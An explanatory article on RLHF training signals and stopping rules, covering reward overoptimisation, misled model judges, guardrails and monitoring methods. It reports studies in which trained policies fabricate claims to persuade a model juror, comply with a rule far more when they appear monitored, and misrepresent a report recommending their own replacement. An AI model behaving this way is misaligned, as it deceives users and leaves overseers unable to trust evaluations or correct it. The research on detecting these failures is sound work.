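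When a sceptical juror started at a probability of 10%, an 8-billion-parameter policy initially raised it by 37 points, and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Over the same period, the number of fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six. Training would have counted as a great success if the target had been the juror's verdict. The trained policies also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained in.

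The reward didn't depend on whether the model's methods were honest, and honest ones could work too. In a separate analysis of 8,800 games, logical arguments were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were fabrication and misrepresentation.

The same language model played the juror and, in a separate step, compared the prosecutor's claims with the evidence. As juror, it ended the games about 96% convinced on average, yet it found more than six fabrications in each game when told to look for them. A developer can therefore ask a judge to check specific claims as well as give an overall verdict. The fabrication counts still depend on that one model's accuracy.

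Model judges don't always mislead. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four model judges compared a policy trained with reinforcement learning to its starting model. The trained policy won 63% of comparisons by the judges' majority vote and 51% by the majority vote of human annotators, who declared far more ties. If ties count as losses, the policy would meet a 60% target with the model judges and miss it with the annotators. But the annotators preferred the starting model in only 9% of comparisons, so they agreed that training had helped. This is a rough check, because there were few annotators and they weren't experts.

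### Different behaviour when nobody is watching

All the tests so far depend on a policy behaving in use as it does during evaluation. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a stopping rule when it doesn't. The reward in their runs covered task quality and obedience to a company rule, so these runs are again a comparison with RLHF. In one task, the company rule was to sell every customer the expensive plan, even if a free one suited them. The team measured how often the model followed the rule in sessions that appeared to be monitored and in matching sessions that did not.

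Each run stopped when monitored compliance improved by less than one percentage point in two consecutive evaluations. The researchers chose this criterion to imitate how a developer might pick a checkpoint, and it didn't include unmonitored sessions. By the time training stopped, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance had grown from 1–18% to 43–95%, depending on the task. More evaluation prompts wouldn't have revealed the gap, because a model that always follows the rule and one that follows it only when observed have the same monitored compliance.

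The researchers had prepared this model beforehand to have traits that made such behaviour likely, and control models without the preparation mostly lacked the effect. In one task, however, two of the four control runs showed gaps of 31 and 39 points, which the team attributes to obedience that had not yet spread to unmonitored sessions. The controls had also received much less fine-tuning in total, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the traits from that of the amount of training. The study shows that a sensible stopping rule can miss this behaviour, but not that ordinary RLHF produces it.

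The results don't favour either shorter or longer runs. One run stopped at step 4, before monitored compliance had started to rise, because its slow start triggered the plateau rule. The gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance was then 2 points, but it reached about 50 when the team let the run continue. In another task, the average gap shrank from about 42 points at the stopping point to 10 by step 18, as the model began to follow the rule in unmonitored sessions too. In the sales task, the gap stayed above 80 points in every run.

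### How far guardrails help

Guardrail metrics can catch damage to any property the developer thinks to measure. Falling Codeforces scores showed such damage in one of DeepSeek-R1's runs, but Rufus-Air's guardrails could detect only large losses. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. The second promise matters as much as the first because the company already had some tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

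Even a well-chosen guardrail can miss rare failures. If a policy gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 500 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no example. A test needs about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Adding more guardrails also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an undamaged policy triggers at least one 64% of the time.

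Some developers build the guardrail into the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. Wei and colleagues got their best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining written guidance, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misaligned tactics. But once a measure is in the reward, the developer needs a different measure of the same property to check the result.

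People who read responses without a checklist can notice problems that have no metric yet, as the GPT-4o testers partly did. They are less likely to catch persuasive errors. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks may fail because developers can be misled like anyone else. Testing on questions with known answers avoids this problem, as does using judges who have enough time and access to the sources. But many requests to a chat model have no known answer, and nobody has time to research every response for an hour, so the mistakes most likely to survive are those that only a lengthy check would reveal.

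Standard safety tests also missed most of the change in the monitored-compliance study. The prepared model's scores for truthfulness, sycophancy and refusing harmless requests matched those of the original model. Its results on a test of honesty under pressure were worse, and worsened again after training on the sales task, but Mitrani Hadida and colleagues doubt that a developer would have rejected the checkpoint for this reason. On one outside test, which measured how often a model misrepresented a report that recommended replacing it, the rate fell from 13% before reinforcement learning to between 4.5% and 11% afterwards, even though the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour grew.

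A developer can look for such a gap by running the same tasks with and without signs of monitoring. This worked in the study because the model showed almost no sign of recognising that it was being tested. A model that did recognise this could behave well in both versions, and the developer would measure no gap.

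## Which signals show that quality has started to fall?

The most direct sign of decline is a falling score on an evaluation that is not used in the reward. Reward models and training logs can also provide warnings, often using fewer resources, but each misses some kinds of decline. The policy has usually already got worse by the time a warning is clear, so stopping on decline also requires returning to an earlier checkpoint.

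### Two falls in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) describes a rule of this kind for platforms that run many customers' fine-tuning jobs on shared GPUs. The platform regularly evaluates each policy on a measure other than the reward, such as a benchmark or a win rate on held-out prompts. When an RLHF job's score falls from one evaluation to the next twice in a row ($k = 2$), the platform ends the job, frees its GPUs and keeps the best checkpoint.

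If a policy scores 60, 64, 67, 66 and 63, the rule stops training after the fifth evaluation and keeps the third checkpoint. If the last two scores are 65 and 66 instead, the counter returns to zero, although the policy is still below its best. An uneven decline can therefore continue for a long time without triggering the rule. Comparing each score with the best so far would detect it.

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated cluster with 64 GPUs and 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF. The other jobs used DPO or LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. About 60% of the RLHF jobs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the rest improved to the end. The researchers evaluated jobs every 15% of a run, and the stopping rules could not use the true type of each job.

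Zhang and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones. A fixed-progress rule stopped every RLHF job at 65% of its planned length. A loss-plateau rule stopped a job when its training loss had improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were of the declining type, and recall is the share of declining jobs that the rule stopped.

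| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Fixed progress | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

The fixed-progress rule saved the most compute, but partly by stopping every healthy RLHF job. Its published false-alarm rate is only 64.5%, evidently because the healthy jobs in that figure include DPO and LoRA jobs, which the rule doesn't stop. If only healthy RLHF jobs were counted, the false-alarm rate for stopping after two falls in a row would be about 2.3% instead of 1.5%, which is still low.

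The loss-plateau rule was no better at identifying declining runs than picking RLHF jobs at random, since its precision matched the share of declining runs among those jobs. This was almost inevitable in the simulation, because training loss levelled off at the same stage in both types of run.

### Patience, interval and noise

With $k = 1$, EvalStop stopped 127 jobs. Only about 92 jobs in the simulation were of the declining type, so at least 35 of those stops were mistakes. With $k = 3$, it stopped 57 jobs and missed at least 35 declining ones. With $k = 4$, it stopped only two jobs, probably because a run that peaks after 55% of its length has few evaluations left.

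How long training continues after the best evaluation depends on the patience (the number of falls required before stopping) and the evaluation interval. If training stops after two falls and the policy is evaluated every 15% of the planned run, it trains for another 30% of the run after its best evaluation.

Evaluating every 5% of a run raised the compute saved to 24%, while evaluating every 30% reduced it to less than 1%. The 24% is suspiciously high, because stopping every declining RLHF run exactly at its peak would save only about 20%. RLHF used nearly all the compute, and 57% of its jobs were of the declining type, with peaks about 65% of the way through on average. The rule must therefore have stopped some runs too soon at the 5% interval, but Zhang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for this test.

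More noise in the evaluation also made the rule less reliable. In the simulation, declining runs lost between 0.10 and 0.30 of their score after the peak. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, which the researchers consider the upper end of the realistic range, precision was 91% and recall was 89%. At 0.12, precision fell to 81% and recall to 70%.

The main weakness of all these results is that the researchers wrote the curves themselves. Every harmful run peaked and then clearly declined, and every healthy run kept improving, whereas real runs often flatten out. If quality is constant and each evaluation has independent noise, three scores in a row will be in descending order one time in six. Over ten evaluations, a rule that stops after two consecutive falls then has a 77% chance of stopping the run. Requiring three consecutive falls reduces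 this to 23%.

Such a false alarm does little harm if the plateau is permanent, but more if the policy would have improved again. With a permanent plateau, the saved checkpoint is about as good as any later one. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is a replay of real training records, so the 98% precision may not hold in real runs.

### What else a developer can monitor

EvalStop also leaves the choice of evaluation to the developer. Scoring held-out prompts with the training reward model, as Rufus-Air's developers did, may show no decline even if quality has fallen. The alternatives differ in the resources they need and the kinds of decline they can miss.

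| Signal | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Judgements or benchmark answers for each checkpoint | Qualities outside the test, small declines |
| Second reward model | Human comparisons kept out of the first model's training | Errors that both models learned from the annotators |
| Disagreement among reward models | Several reward models | Errors that all of them share |
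| Unusual internal representations | A specially trained reward model and responses from the starting model | Bad responses that resemble ordinary ones |
| Rewards on the hardest recent prompts | Training logs and a trustworthy reward | Any flaw in the reward |

### A second reward model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the split-data experiment that Lambert recounts, in which one reward model trains the policy and a second checks it. They used policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and described the experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

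The two reward models' scores agreed closely at first but eventually diverged in every case, with the training reward model giving the higher scores. The figure of 150,000 samples comes from a run in which both reward models had 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, so that figure is not a general limit.

The two reward models' scores can also diverge while quality is still rising. Suppose a response's score is the sum of its true reward, an error that both reward models share and an error specific to one model. These parts are independent and normally distributed across the starting model's responses, with variances of 1, 0.2 and 0.3. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, each part of the training score rises by its variance divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1/2$, the training score rises by 3, the second model's score by 2.4 and the true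 reward by 2.

In this example the gap between the models is 0.6, although quality is still improving. A fall in the second model's score would be a better reason to stop than the first sign of a gap. The second model also overstates the true gain by 0.4 because of the shared error, and comparing the two models can't reveal this. For the same reason, Bai and colleagues warn that their experiments aren't conclusive.

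Splitting the data also leaves each reward model with only half of it to learn from. A developer who needs all the data for one model could instead check whether the policy's scores are still within the range of scores in the original comparison data. Early in the Anthropic project, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of that range, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal part. Many policies from this period recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

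The team concluded that it had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. No single stopping point would have suited both, so it trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Unusually high scores show that the reward model has few similar examples to rely on, but they don't prove that quality has fallen.

### Disagreement among reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determined the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. This approach avoids splitting the data among the models but makes them more likely to share mistakes.

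Suppose the five models score one response 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all give a second response 3.5. The first response has the higher average, 4, but only because one model's score is far above the rest. The second response ranks higher if we use the lowest score instead, or if we subtract half the variance from the average, which leaves the first response with 2 and the second with 3.5.

Coste and colleagues used these two calculations as rewards, not as signals to stop. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO and treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. Both rewards reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it with no notable loss in performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a KL penalty 20 times as strong, and the final policy was clearly worse.

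Without a KL penalty, some overoptimisation remained under both rewards, so five models that differ only by seed don't disagree enough to prevent every decline. A developer could still plot their average disagreement on held-out prompts and stop when it rises sharply. Coste and colleagues didn't test this, so there is no evidence for a particular threshold.

### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before scoring it. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model whose representation keeps information that helps predict human preferences and discards as much else as possible. They then compared the representations of responses from before and after RLHF. Most of the responses that GPT-4 flagged as overoptimised had representations far from those of any response the starting model had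 written.

Their *cluster separation index* summarises these distances. To calculate it, they group similar responses from the policy, measure the distance from the centre of each group to the nearest response by the starting model, multiply each distance by the number of responses in the group and add the results. If 90 responses form a group at a distance of 1 and ten form a group at a distance of 20, the index is 290, and the ten outliers contribute more than two thirds of it.

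In a run that used an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The researchers calculated the index with InfoRM even though the ordinary model supplied the reward, so a developer can use InfoRM purely as a monitor. They found the ordinary model's own representation unsuitable because its outliers were often normal responses.

The index jumped when outliers appeared on 16 datasets, but both come from the same representation, which weakens the confirmation. The link to quality depends on GPT-4's labels. The labelling instructions described conspicuous faults, such as excessive caution, ignoring the user's intent and meaningless repetition, so a persuasive answer with a subtle mistake might not stand out.

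Miao and colleagues also propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average previous change, but they report no test of this rule. It would catch a sudden jump but could miss a gradual change. If the change doubled at every evaluation, the rule would not stop training until the eleventh change, which would be 1,024 times as large as the first. The team acknowledges that its monitoring has some delay and requires extra responses to test prompts.

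A later version, from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), measures the share of responses that are outliers. It calculates each response's distance from the centre of the starting model's responses, adjusted for how much those responses vary in each direction. It counts a response as an outlier if a distance that large would have a very low probability, say below 1%, under a bell-curve distribution.

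This gives the developer a baseline that the older index lacks. If the bell-curve assumption holds, about 1% of the starting model's responses would be outliers, so a share of 20% would show that the policy had changed a great deal. But a high share doesn't show that the change is bad, because a policy that has learned to answer better could also write responses unlike the starting model's.

### Rewards on the hardest recent questions

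Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, choose a checkpoint using only the training logs. They take the questions from the 100 steps before each checkpoint and rank them by how improbable the policy's answers were under the policy itself, averaged over tokens. The checkpoint's score is the average reward on the few per cent of questions with the most uncertain answers. They reason that hard questions give a better comparison because all checkpoints do well on easy ones.

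The runs used maths questions with checkable answers, not human preferences. The team trained three models with at most a billion parameters on three datasets and tested the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks. The method gave the best result or tied for it in 20 of 36 cases, more than any of the four alternatives, which included average training reward and reward on separate validation questions.

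The comparison slightly favours the new method because the researchers chose the share of questions to use by accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks. Each checkpoint's score is also an average over only about 24 questions, with eight questions per step and a share of 3%.

Applying the method to RLHF would be risky. In a maths run, a reward on a hard question means the answer was right, but a reward model can give a high score by mistake, and a policy that exploits the mistake will score well on hard prompts too. A developer could still use the logs to choose difficult prompts for an outside judge, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't study this.

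### Keeping a signal out of the reward

Adding a warning signal to the reward makes it less useful for monitoring. Miao and colleagues (2025) penalise responses whose representations are far from those of the starting model, and they use the same distance to monitor the run. The penalty may well improve the policy, but training now favours responses with small distances whether or not they are good, so a low share of outliers is no longer much evidence of quality.

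Using a signal only to decide when to stop puts much less optimization pressure on it than including it in the reward. Suppose that, on average, 1% of checkpoints have a flaw that gives them a misleadingly good score. Even if flawed checkpoints always score highest, choosing the best of 20 has at most a 20% chance of selecting one. That limit doesn't apply when the signal is part of the reward, because every update can then make such flaws more common and introduce ones that would otherwise never have appeared.

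Choosing one of 20 checkpoints corresponds to about 2 nats of selection under the best-of-$n$ formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, whereas a PPO run can move a policy by 100 nats or more. This is only a rough analogy, since the formula describes a choice among responses, not checkpoints.

The signal protects less the more often the developer uses it to choose between models. Trying 50 combinations of settings and saving 20 checkpoints from each run produces 1,000 candidates. If 1% of them have a flaw, there will probably be about ten flawed candidates, and those will score higher on the signal. If each new run also starts from the previous winner, the effects of selection accumulate, and the developer is in effect slowly training on the signal.

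Scoring the best checkpoint again on fresh prompts corrects the upward bias from picking it when its high score was luck. But a policy that has learned to exploit a weakness in the judge will also exploit it on new prompts, so the developer needs a different kind of judge to detect this.

Keeping a signal out of the reward doesn't remove the errors it shares with the reward model. A stopping rule can also only choose among the checkpoints a run produces, whereas a penalty can lead training to better ones, as it did for Coste and colleagues. None of these studies directly compares adding a signal to the reward with using it only for stopping. A good test would train the main reward model on half of the comparison data and a second model on the other half. One run would add the second model to the reward, another would use it only to decide when to stop, and a gold model would judge the results.

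### Renewing the reward model

A decline may mean that the reward model is out of date, not that the policy can't improve further. Bai and colleagues found their reward models least reliable at high scores, where they had little data. So roughly every week, they had people compare responses from their best policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they collected data from several saved versions at once. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly better.

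Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this process over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human annotators. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on these choices. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps.

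In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. This gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. But training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also worked much better than stopping after one round, so comparisons of the current policy's responses seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

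Restarting from the supervised model each round was the most reliable choice of starting policy. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy failed to recover from overoptimisation, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

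A new reward model therefore won't fix a policy that has already trained too long. A team that plans to continue from its current policy should first return to a checkpoint from before the decline. Restarting from the supervised model makes a late stop less harmful, but the team has to repeat the whole policy run and collect new comparisons. Since gains level off after three rounds, a fourth may not be worth the extra work, although the models in this study were too small to show where the limit lies for larger ones.
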